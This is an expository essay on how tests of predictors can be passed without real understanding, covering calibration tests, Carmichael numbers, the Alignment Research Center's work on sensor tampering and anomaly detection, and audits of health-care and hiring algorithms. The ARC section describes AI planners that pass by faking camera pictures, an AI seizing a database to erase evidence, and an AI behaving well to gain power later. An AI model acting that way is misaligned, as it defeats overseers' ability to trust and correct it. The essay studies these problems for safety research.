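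A better algorithm threatens these tests more than a faster machine does. A large quantum computer could factor efficiently, which would make the factoring test useless at any practical length. As far as anyone knows, the PSPACE test would still work.

However, a forecaster can fail these tests only if the recorded outcomes contain the solution to a hard problem, such as the prime factors of a large number. Ordinary weather records don't, so every forecaster passes on them. A tester could add such problems to the record, but would then learn more about the forecaster's computing power than about their knowledge of the weather.

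### Passing as the design goal

The same mathematics is useful to honest forecasters. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) represents a test as a gambler, called Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts. If Skeptic gets rich, the forecasts were bad. Each day, Skeptic first announces how much to stake on rain for every possible forecast p, with a negative stake meaning a bet on dry weather.

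If the stake changes continuously with p, the forecaster can always keep Skeptic's capital from growing, whether or not it rains. Suppose the record so far leads Skeptic to stake 6 − 10p. The forecaster announces 0.6, which makes the stake zero. If Skeptic would bet on rain at every p, the forecaster announces 1, and at those odds a bet on rain can't win anything. This works even against Dawid's sequence, because a continuous stake can't jump between forecasts just below 0.5 and just above it.

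*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this approach from yes/no outcomes to probability distributions over words, test scores or rainfall in many places. The designer chooses a class of tests, which may be infinite, and the algorithm produces forecasts that pass all of them on any sequence of outcomes. The tests have the equivalent of sample access. After T rounds, each test's average result on real outcomes differs from its average on simulated outcomes by at most a constant divided by √T. Even exactly correct forecasts would show a difference of about that size by chance.

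One example is rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check the average for each state and the correlation between each pair of states, and how both vary with features such as atmospheric measurements. In a simple case, the bound on the error in a state's average is 4√(3/T), on a scale where rainfall is at most 1. The bound is 0.11 after ten years of daily forecasts and would take about 1,300 years to reach 0.01, although the actual errors may be much smaller.

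Each day's forecast assigns probabilities to only 51 possible combinations of rainfall. Real rainfall would almost never match one of them exactly, so a test for exact matches would expose the forecasts immediately. The chosen tests check only averages and pairs, so they can't detect the mismatch.

### What a pass is worth

If no test can distinguish a model from reality, Farina and Perdomo describe it as effectively the real process. As with the bank's forecast of repayments, this description is reasonable for any purpose that the tests express. Suppose a shop pays $20 to set up an umbrella stand, which brings in $50 if it rains. On days with a calibrated forecast of 0.6, the stand earns 0.6 × $50 − $20 = $10 on average, whether or not the forecaster understands the weather.

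Now suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is calibrated, and the shop sets up the stand every day and earns an average of $5 a day. An expert who alternates between 1 and 0 is calibrated too, but the shop then sets up the stand only on rainy days and earns an average of $15 a day. If the tester adds tests that take yesterday's weather into account, even a defensive forecaster has to learn the alternation to pass. A richer class of tests therefore makes the forecasts useful for more purposes.

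Passing the tests is weak evidence of understanding. Olszewski and Sandroni note that forecasts designed to pass may stay far from the true probabilities. Farina and Perdomo say that when hidden linear equations generate the data, their algorithm passes its tests without recovering the equations.

Sandroni and Shmaya show that if the weather can follow any process at all, an ignorant forecaster can pass every test of the record that true experts pass, but can't learn to predict as the expert does. They also show that if the order of rainy and dry days makes no difference, the forecaster can learn to predict almost exactly as the expert does, yet a test of an infinite record can still distinguish the two, so a forecaster who fails may still be useful.

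Like the lender who knew about the parity, a forecaster can pass while withholding information. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) compares how much informed and uninformed forecasters can gain by influencing others while staying calibrated. In the shop example, a company that rents out umbrella stands by the day might know that it rains every other day and still announce 0.5 every evening, because the shop then rents a stand twice as often.

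## The Fermat primality test and the numbers that fool it

The forecaster in the last case set out to fool the test. False passes can also become common unintentionally, when a test makes rare errors and someone searches for candidates that pass. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains this with a test for prime numbers. The centre is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

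### The test and its exceptions

To test whether n is prime, pick a random whole number a below n, the *base*, and divide a^n by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a, or in symbols:

a^n ≡ a (mod n)

With base 2, the number 7 passes because 2^7 = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 15 fails because 2^15 = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 15. Repeated squaring makes the calculation fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

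Fermat's little theorem guarantees that a prime passes the test for every base. Some composite numbers, called *Carmichael numbers*, also pass for every base. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

By the same theorem, a^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, unless 11 divides a. Since 560 is a multiple of 10, a^560 also leaves a remainder of 1, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If 11 does divide a, both remainders are 0. The same argument works for 3 and 17. All three primes therefore divide a^561 − a, and so does their product, 561.

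A composite number n is a Carmichael number if no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each of its prime factors p. The centre's post omits the first condition, but without it 9 would qualify, even though 9 fails the test with base 2. Any other composite number fails for at least a third of the bases, so the chance that it passes with 40 random bases is below one in ten million.

### What a search does to the error rate

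There are 78,498 primes and 43 Carmichael numbers below one million. If someone picks numbers at random from this range and tests each with enough bases, only about one in 1,800 of the numbers that pass is composite.

Now suppose someone needs a prime with an additional property, and tests numbers with that property until one passes.

| Numbers searched, below one million | Primes | Carmichael numbers | False share of passes |
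|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78,498 | 43 | 0.05% |
| n − 1 is divisible by 720 | About 400 | 7 | About 1.7% |
| n is above 3 and divisible by 3 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The second condition makes a false pass about 30 times more likely, although it looks harmless. A Carmichael number n needs n − 1 to have many divisors, so the condition favours Carmichael numbers. The third condition excludes every prime, so any number that passes is a false pass. The test classifies more than 99.99 percent of the 333,332 numbers in that search correctly, and the search returns only the three it gets wrong, which are 561, 62,745 and 656,601.

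If a fraction ε of all passes are false and a search keeps a fraction γ of all passes, then at most ε/γ of the passes it keeps are false. For the second condition, γ is about 0.5 percent and the limit is about 11 percent. For the third, the limit is above 100 percent, so the low average error guarantees nothing. A more powerful search can satisfy stricter conditions, which lowers γ and raises the limit.

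An auditor who checks a test on random cases measures ε, but a user of the search needs the error rate among the candidates the search favours. The search creates Goodhart pressure without an adversary, even if the searcher doesn't know that Carmichael numbers exist. Experiments on language models, discussed in a later case, measure a similar effect.

### Stronger tests

The Miller–Rabin test removes the exceptions by looking at square roots of 1. If x² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then n divides (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so x itself must leave a remainder of 1 or n − 1. The test starts with a^(n−1) and keeps halving the exponent for as long as the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even. For 561 and base 2, it finds:

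| Power | 2^560 | 2^280 | 2^140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 1 | 1 | 67 |

So 67² leaves a remainder of 1, and 561 divides 66 × 68 without dividing either factor. It can't be prime.

Every odd composite number fails this test for at least three quarters of the bases, so its chance of passing with 20 random bases is less than one in a trillion. No search can find a composite for which the test does worse. A search that tries a trillion composites may still find about one false pass, but using ten more bases makes false passes about a million times rarer. The tester must pick the bases after seeing the number. If the tester is known to use only base 2, a search can return 2,047 = 23 × 89, which passes.

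The AKS test, named after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, replaces the number a in the Fermat test with a + X, where X is an unknown. If n is prime, then

(a + X)^n ≡ a + X^n (mod n)

For n = 3 and a = 1, the left side is 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, and the middle terms vanish because 3 divides them. For n = 561, dividing the coefficient of X³ by 561 leaves a remainder of 187, so the two sides differ. Writing out every term would take far too long for a large n, so the randomized version that the Alignment Research Center describes sets X^r = 1 for some small r. Composite numbers still fail this version with high probability.

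In hindsight, both tests look like small changes to Fermat's. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found an efficient test without exceptions in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the stronger tests from it automatically. The centre worries that *gradient descent*, which trains a neural network by making many small adjustments, might find something like the Fermat test and never find the more complex tests. It wants a method that builds the stronger test by pointing to parts of the weak one and varying them, using less additional information than the weak test contains. It considers this plausible, particularly for AKS.

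### Cameras that show a diamond

The same problem could arise with measurements of the physical world. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and an AI model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. Suppose a planner uses this model to search for actions after which the cameras will show the diamond. The diamond may really be there, or the actions may have tampered with the cameras.

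If nobody tampered with the cameras in the training data, "the cameras show a diamond" was a reliable sign that the diamond was safe. But if faking the picture is easier than protecting the diamond from a well-equipped thief, most of the plans that pass may rely on fake pictures. The AI doesn't have to understand a method of tampering to use it, because the search only requires the model to predict correctly that the picture will look good.

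We could solve the problem with an efficient *discriminator*, an algorithm that determines which mechanism produced a given good picture. The Alignment Research Center considers what happens if no efficient discriminator exists.

| Approach | Why it runs into trouble |
|---|---|
| Flag pictures that the model predicts for an unusual reason | Telling the reasons apart requires the discriminator |
| Reward the model for honest answers | Training can't teach a skill that no efficient algorithm has |
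| Study the model's internal workings | Understanding them still provides no efficient way to classify a given plan |
| Have AI systems debate or help people judge | The best predictions come from an opaque model, and the helpers can't classify them either |
| Train evaluators step by step with AI assistance | People and their assistants must protect the cameras against planners with such models |
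| Study the habits that training produces | Planning with such a model leads to the same problem if it is an effective way to act |

Some of these failures are worse than others. Debate might only produce systems too weak to compete with rivals, and the centre thinks it very plausible that assisted evaluators could protect the sensors. Even if the general problem has no solution, it may remain manageable for a long time, possibly after systems become fairly superhuman.

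The argument depends on mechanisms that nobody can efficiently distinguish, and the post identifies no clear example. Primality comes closest, but good primality tests exist. Even so, the post gives only about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

The figure is low partly because the principle would have to cover so much, including number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks. The lack of a counterexample is weak evidence while nobody can define "different mechanisms" precisely. Another reason is that a discriminator might exist without any automatic way to find it, as was the case with primes.

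### Proposed remedies

The post's first remedy is to make tampering harder than the intended task, using many redundant sensors and AI systems that look for weaknesses in those sensors. In the number example, the equivalent is making Carmichael numbers with the desired property much harder to find than primes with it. The defenders can be very conservative and reject any plan that leaves something suspicious in the recordings.

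But if a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a database, an AI that seizes the database can erase all the evidence. The centre also considers a world unstable if its most capable AI systems would tamper with the sensors and only the defenders' physical strength stops them.

A more modest remedy is to make tampering so hard that it can't happen by accident. The planner would then have to aim at tampering, and perhaps an overseer could detect that aim even if the predictive model can't distinguish the outcomes. But the planner, too, might find successful plans without distinguishing the mechanisms. A plan could also create another AI that does the tampering. The centre replies that this AI would have to tamper deliberately, so an overseer may be able to detect its aim in the same way.

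The last remedy is to define what it means for an AI to "know" that it is tampering, build a detector for known tampering, and verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to work. This seems the least developed of the three remedies, because nobody has the definition of knowledge it depends on.

Another idea is to check for inconsistencies, which incomplete tampering tends to produce. If a plan fakes the pictures from two cameras, removing one step might leave one camera showing the diamond and the other an empty vault. But an honest plan can also fail this check. If a thief is attacking both cameras and the AI defends them, removing one defensive step produces the same inconsistency.

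### The no-coincidence principle

In 2025 the centre took up a related but more precise question. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation. If the principle also holds for neural networks, their surprising behaviour has an explanation, and an auditor could try to use that explanation to tell one mechanism from another.

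The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the principle for reversible circuits, which never map two different inputs to the same output. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 inputs ending in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^(−445). Some circuits produce none for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

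The conjecture is that there is a checking program V, running in polynomial time, that reads a circuit and a piece of advice, and that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice can point out structure in the circuit without proving that the property holds. If the conjecture required 100 percent instead of 99, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

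The 99 percent is an average over random circuits, so it has the same weakness as the Fermat test. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Such a circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. The centre expects that V would have to accept based on this structure alone, so about 63 percent of its acceptances among these circuits would be false. A developer who searched for circuits that V accepts could end up with many false acceptances. The conjecture concerns whether explanations exist, and proving it would not make V a safe test for selected circuits.

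### Objections and later work

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of the conjecture's proponents says many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. A critic argues that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reply is that the principle covers only coincidences so unlikely that no circuit should have them by chance. In the centre's experiments, small circuits with the property had an obvious structure that explained it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens in larger circuits.

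*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. But the Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study when a wide neural network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs. A rare pattern in the outputs is surprising only if they are nearly independent. Each artificial neuron applies an activation function to its input, and this function must be nonlinear and average zero on normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets the second condition only after about 0.4 is subtracted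 from its output. Without this shift, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper. The result concerns networks before training, so it provides a baseline and doesn't show that trained networks have explanations.

An explanation may also exist that nobody can find in the finished network. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by one of its researchers, notes that most cryptographers believe programs can be rewritten to hide everything except their input-output behaviour. The centre therefore plans to record structure as training adds it to the network. An auditor would then need access to the training process, not just to the code as in the medical example.

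The recorded structure is meant to help estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, without assuming that its unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The account illustrates this with the numbers up to 2^30, assigning +1 to each number with an even number of prime factors and −1 to each with an odd number. Suppose a sample of 1,000 numbers has 540 with +1 and 460 with −1, for a sum of 80. Ordinary sampling estimates the average over all the numbers as 80/1,000 = 0.08. The centre's method starts with a general reason to expect an average of zero and adjusts the estimate only for the numbers checked, which gives 80/2^30, or less than one in ten million. This estimate can be very poor if the reason for expecting zero is wrong, so the method also requires advice about any structure that makes it wrong.

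Even a good estimate of how often a catastrophe detector will go off is of limited use if the detector misses catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it.

The research has made less progress on its original purpose, detecting unusual mechanisms. According to the Alignment Research Center account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and it is mostly "on the back burner". A detector could also raise false alarms. If a thief brings a new type of drill and the AI stops it in a new way, the reason the diamond is safe is unusual, but the diamond is still safe. The detector could also miss a theft, because an AI that always behaved well in order to gain power later might steal the diamond for that same reason.

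In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who worked at ARC for a little over a year explains why they became sceptical of its plans. A commenter who has since returned to ARC replies that it had much clearer answers to most of the researcher's questions in 2026 than in 2025. The commenter describes the new answers as bolder and easier to falsify, and expects this to help ARC succeed or fail faster.

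## A health-care score and the decisions made from it

American hospitals used an algorithm's score to choose patients for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but at the same score Black patients were sicker. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the algorithm predicted something different from what the hospitals wanted to know, much as the cameras in the last case recorded a picture of the diamond when the owner cared about the diamond itself.

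*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with patients' later costs and health records.

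| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Costs for Black and White patients with the same score differed by only 3 to 4 percent, but Black patients at the cutoff had 26 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

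American health care spends an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including transport, job and childcare demands, and distrust of the health system. Whatever the causes, a score that accurately predicts cost must be lower for these patients than their health would justify.

A larger distinguisher class would not help here, because the tests in the earlier cases compare real outcomes with simulated ones, and the outcome in this case is cost. Adding tests for race, every illness and every combination of them would only force the score to follow costs more closely. An auditor who read the code would see that the algorithm predicts cost and could ask whether that is the right target, but no comparison with real costs would lead an auditor to ask this. The Society of Actuaries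 had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

### Changing the predicted quantity

Choosing cost made some sense, because the programme was partly meant to save money. To see how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table compares two of them by the patients they placed in the top 3 percent.

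| Predicted quantity | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

All three algorithms predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could have defended any of them. But changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group.

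The study's best-known result is a simulated increase in the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation replaced white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. It used patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm knows in advance, and it didn't bring in sick white patients from below the cutoff. These two features probably explain much of the difference between 46.5 percent and the 26.7 percent that a retrained algorithm achieved.

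According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 percent on one measure (Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent). *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's data extend the finding beyond that centre, but only for the same algorithm.

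### Decision OI

Now suppose the target is right, and the score is the probability that a patient will have a medical crisis next year without extra help. A clinic wants to use it to decide whom to enrol. Enrolling a patient who would not have had a crisis wastes $1,000, and leaving out a patient who does have one costs $4,000. The other two combinations cost nothing.

For a patient with score v, the clinic expects to lose $1,000 × (1 − v) by enrolling and $4,000 × v by not enrolling. It should therefore enrol everyone with a score of at least 0.2. Suppose the audit sample has 1,000 patients from before the programme began.

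| Score | Patients | Decision | Predicted crises | Real crises | Predicted loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 500 | Enrol | 150 | 100 | $350,000 | $400,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | Leave out | 50 | 100 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 200 | 200 | $550,000 | $800,000 |

The score predicts the total number of crises exactly, but the clinic loses $250 more per patient than it expected.

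*Decision OI* rules out this kind of surprise. Let ℓ(y, a) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y, and let k(v) be the best action if v is the true probability. As before, y is the real outcome and y′ the simulated one. A predictor p satisfies decision OI for a family of losses, with tolerance β, if for every loss in the family

|mean of ℓ(y, k(p(i))) − mean of ℓ(y′, k(p(i)))| ≤ β

The loss the clinic expects from the scores is then within β of the loss it actually incurs.

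This is outcome indistinguishability for one particular test. The test takes a patient's outcome and score, computes the clinic's decision, and returns the loss. It becomes an accept-or-reject test if it accepts with probability equal to the loss divided by $4,000. It then accepts 20 percent of real outcomes and 13.75 percent of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.0625. A decision rule combined with a loss is therefore a distinguisher, and a guarantee on predictions carries over to the decision only if the class contains this distinguisher or tests that imply it. The clinic's score would pass if the class contained only the test "had a crisis".

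An auditor doesn't need to know the clinic's costs in advance. Changing the costs moves the threshold, so the auditor can check calibration over every interval of scores. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) explains that such tests capture decision OI for all *proper* losses, those for which reporting the true probability minimizes expected loss. Any loss becomes proper once the decision maker takes the best action for each score.

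They distinguish a surprise from a regret, which is a loss that the clinic could have avoided by using the same scores differently. In the example, the clinic has a surprise but no regret. Both groups have a true crisis rate of 0.2, at which enrolling a patient and not enrolling them each lose $800 on average, so any rule based on the score would have lost $800,000. If a missed crisis cost $5,000, the clinic would still enrol only the patients with a score of 0.3. It would lose $900,000, whereas enrolling everyone would have lost $800,000, so its regret would be $100,000.

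A perfectly calibrated score prevents both. As Gopalan and Hu note, anyone who has only a calibrated forecast does best by acting as if its probabilities were true.

### One predictor for many losses

The absence of regret means only that the clinic is using this score well. A score that is the same for every patient can also be calibrated, so the clinic might also ask whether a simple rule based on patients' files, such as enrolling everyone over 70, would do better.

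*Omniprediction* answers this for many decision makers at once. Fix a family of losses and a benchmark class C of rules that choose an action from a patient's file. A predictor p is an *omnipredictor*, with tolerance ε, if for every loss ℓ in the family

mean of ℓ(y, k(p(i))) ≤ lowest mean of ℓ(y, c(i)) over rules c in C + ε

The best benchmark rule may differ for each loss, but the predictor stays the same. A clinic that puts the cost of a missed crisis at $9,000 and one that puts it at $4,000 can use the same scores with different thresholds, without training anything.

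Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, in *Loss Minimization through the lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, introduced a stronger property called *loss OI*. For each loss and each benchmark rule c, it uses the test

u(i, y, p(i)) = ℓ(y, c(i)) − ℓ(y, k(p(i)))

which measures how much more the benchmark rule loses than the decision based on the score. On simulated outcomes, the average can't be negative, because the scores are the true probabilities there and k picks the best action for them. If the predictor passes the test with tolerance α, the average on real outcomes is at least −α. The decisions based on the score therefore lose at most α more than the benchmark rule, so loss OI implies omniprediction.

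Researchers had built most omnipredictors from multicalibration or from *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which requires calibration in the whole population and multiaccuracy in the groups. Until October 2026, no one had shown whether omniprediction needs any such property. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) then proved, in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, that omniprediction does not even require the average score to match the average outcome.

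Their example uses a parity, like the lender's. Suppose every applicant with an even number of yeses repays and every applicant with an odd number defaults, with half the applicants in each group. The benchmark rules can use only some of the features, so any group they pick repays at a rate of 0.5. A flat score of 0.5 is then an omnipredictor. Raising the score to 1 for everyone who will repay, and leaving the others at 0.5, moves scores only towards the truth, which can't increase a decision maker's loss. Some lenders will now approve applicants they would have refused, but all of these applicants repay. The new score is still an omnipredictor, although its average is 0.75 and only half the applicants repay.

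A lender that earns $150 on a repaid loan and loses $100 on a default will lend at any score of at least 0.4. With 1,000 applicants, it lends to everyone and expects to earn 750 × $150 − 250 × $100 = $87,500, but it earns $25,000. No benchmark rule would have earned more, even though the lender's profit forecast was $62,500 too high.

The same construction works whenever outcomes follow a yes/no pattern that the benchmark rules can barely predict. Computing the misleading score is about as hard as computing the pattern, so a developer with enough knowledge or computing power could do it and an auditor might not. An investor who priced these loans by their average score would pay too much, even though the omniprediction guarantee held. But this deception is easy to detect, because the test "repaid" accepts half the real outcomes and three quarters of the simulated ones.

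Casacuberta and colleagues prove the opposite for loss OI, which they show is equivalent, up to constant factors in the error, to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy in which the losses determine what to check. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues had shown that this property is sufficient for loss OI, and the new proof shows it is also necessary.

The proof needs a *neutral* action, which has the same loss whatever happens, and a benchmark class that includes the rule of always taking it. For the clinic, we can measure losses relative to having no programme. Leaving a patient out then always has a loss of 0, while enrolling a patient saves $4,000 if there would have been a crisis and wastes $1,000 otherwise. When loss OI compares the clinic's decisions with always leaving patients out, the loss from leaving them out is the same for real and simulated outcomes. Any difference must come from the clinic's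 own decisions, so loss OI with tolerance α gives decision OI with tolerance α. The loss of each benchmark rule therefore also differs by at most 2α between real and simulated outcomes.

A buyer who wants reliable loss forecasts as well as good decisions therefore needs some calibration and some multiaccuracy. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues give an algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy that needs about as much computation as multiaccuracy alone.

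### What it costs to audit for regret

An auditor may also want to measure how much decision makers could gain by adjusting a score before acting on it. The largest gain over all proper losses is called the *calibration decision loss*. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that how hard it is to measure this loss depends on which adjustments are allowed.

| Adjustments allowed | Can an auditor detect a large gain from a finite sample? |
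|---|---|
| Any function of the score | No |
| Functions that change no faster than the score | No |
| Rising curves | Yes |
| Functions that cross each level a limited number of times | Yes |

If any function of the score counts as a test, the auditor may not have enough data, because every patient may have a slightly different score. Each score would then occur only once, and the auditor can't estimate a rate from a single outcome. Rounding the scores to ten values would solve this, but the audit would then cover only the rounded score.

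The second row is more surprising. An adjustment that can change only at a limited rate can still cross 0.5 any number of times if its oscillations are small enough, and a decision maker with a threshold at 0.5 changes the decision at every crossing. The number of outcomes needed depends on d, the VC dimension of the yes/no rules obtained by thresholding the adjusted score. On the order of d/ε² outcomes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and at least on the order of √d are necessary. Since d is infinite for the adjustments in the second row, no finite number of outcomes is enough for them.

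If losses also change gradually with the score, the audit becomes possible again for these functions. The impossibility therefore comes from sharp cutoffs, such as the hospital's 97th percentile.

For rising curves, an old method called *pool adjacent violators* corrects the scores as well as measuring the problem. Suppose three groups of equal size have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and crisis rates of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.20. The last two rates are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the new scores are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this single correction does about as well as the best rising curve for every proper loss at once.

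The merged score hides that the middle group has the highest risk. A clinic with a threshold of 0.25 would do best to enrol only that group. No rising curve leads to this decision, so an audit limited to rising curves doesn't count the missed gain. Such an audit is suitable only if the auditor has some other reason to trust the ranking.

### Decisions outside the guarantee

The guarantee can also fail because a decision maker's loss is outside the family. Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.3 and another 100 have 0.5, but 40 in each group have a crisis. The clinic with a threshold of 0.2 enrols all 200 and gets the loss it expects, because the two errors cancel. Another clinic loses $2,000 on each unnecessary place and $3,000 on each missed crisis, so its threshold is 0.4. It enrols only the patients with a score of 0.5 and expects to lose $190,000, but loses $240,000. An audit that used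 only the first clinic's loss would not detect this difference.

Doctors also know things that the score leaves out. Say 200 patients have a score of 0.15, and 30 of them have a crisis, as predicted. A doctor knows that 50 of these patients live alone, and 18 of the 50 have a crisis. If the doctor enrols the 50, only 32 places go to patients who would have had no crisis, compared with the 42.5 that the score implies. The doctor's private knowledge made the decisions better than anyone could predict from the audit, whereas the lender in the parity example used private knowledge to pass over good borrowers. To cover either decision maker, the tests would need to include what that person knows.

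A physician's diagnosis may depend on whether the software shows a confidence score, a warning or no prediction at all. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) extends outcome indistinguishability to this situation. For each kind of presentation, its model predicts the physician's final diagnosis together with the correct one. A hospital can then choose when to consult a physician and what to show, and can change the cost it assigns to a consultation without retraining the model.

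The guarantee requires past data on every kind of presentation the hospital might choose, and it covers only losses and costs from a stated family. In three experiments, the method did about as well as the alternatives or better. One experiment used observed interactions between radiologists and AI, but another used simulated human responses fitted to real data, so it is weaker evidence of how people would react to a new presentation.

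Limited places cause another problem, because enrolling one patient then means leaving out another. Suppose 500 patients have a score of 0.3, and the score is calibrated, so 150 of them have a crisis. All 500 qualify under the clinic's threshold of 0.2, but the clinic has only 100 places. If it picks 100 patients at random, the programme prevents about 30 crises and saves 30 × $4,000 − 70 × $1,000 = $50,000.

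If the clinic instead takes the first 100 patients who phone, it may get healthier people. Suppose 10 of the callers and 140 of the other 400 patients would have had a crisis. The score is still perfectly calibrated for the 500, but the programme now loses $50,000. The audit didn't include the test "phoned first and had a crisis" because nobody regarded the phone queue as part of the decision rule.

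A clinic can create the same problem by using the score selectively, such as by following it at one site and ignoring it at another. Decision OI applies to the rule people actually follow, including the queue and the exceptions. It also concerns average losses, so a rule it covers may still give places to patients at one site and refuse equally sick patients at the other. These gaps can combine over a series of decisions.

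### Auditing the predictor or the decisions

One reply is that these are policy problems, which auditors should keep separate from the predictor. Omniprediction supports this view because it lets a developer train the predictor once, without knowing how much a missed crisis matters to each hospital. Each hospital can then set its own priorities and defend them openly. Changing a threshold is also much easier than retraining a model with one hospital's priorities built in.

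This seems right for thresholds and costs, but someone has to choose what to predict before the predictor exists. In the hospital study, that choice affected who got help more than most thresholds could have. Publishing separate scores for cost and health would at least have forced the hospital to choose between them.

The opposing view is that auditors should examine decisions directly, since patients receive places in the programme rather than scores. Doctors and administrative rules determined who finally entered the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues also examined these decisions, comparing the enrolled patients, who made up 1.3 percent of the sample, with those that four simulated rules would have chosen.

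| How patients get a place | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| At random within each score level, at the actual enrolment rate | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions within each score level | 26.9% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions overall | 29.2% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the algorithm's bias. This may overstate the correction, because the difference between actual enrolment and random selection within score levels could easily be due to chance. Having doctors involved in the decisions therefore gave Black patients little protection.

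A direct audit catches errors from any source, including the wrong target, private information and the phone queue. But it covers one hospital at a time, and it comes after patients have missed out. It also has to allow for the programme itself improving the health of those who enrol. (Obermeyer and colleagues checked that this effect was not large in their data.)

An auditor who checks decisions still has to choose a target. Black patients were 11.9 percent of the sample and 19.2 percent of those enrolled, so an auditor who only counted enrolled patients by race might have concluded that the programme favoured them. Their disadvantage appears only when the auditor compares equally sick patients, which requires a measure of health that doesn't come from medical bills.

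## A hiring pipeline built from fair stages

Employers usually decide in several stages, unlike the clinic, which made one decision from one score. Only applicants who pass one stage reach the next. Every stage can look fair in its own audit even if most hires come from one group.

Suppose a company has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It hires everyone who passes both a résumé screen and an online test. An auditor runs both the screen and the test on all 200 applicants.

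| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the résumé screen | 50 | 50 |
| Pass the online test | 50 | 50 |
| Pass both | 50 | 25 |

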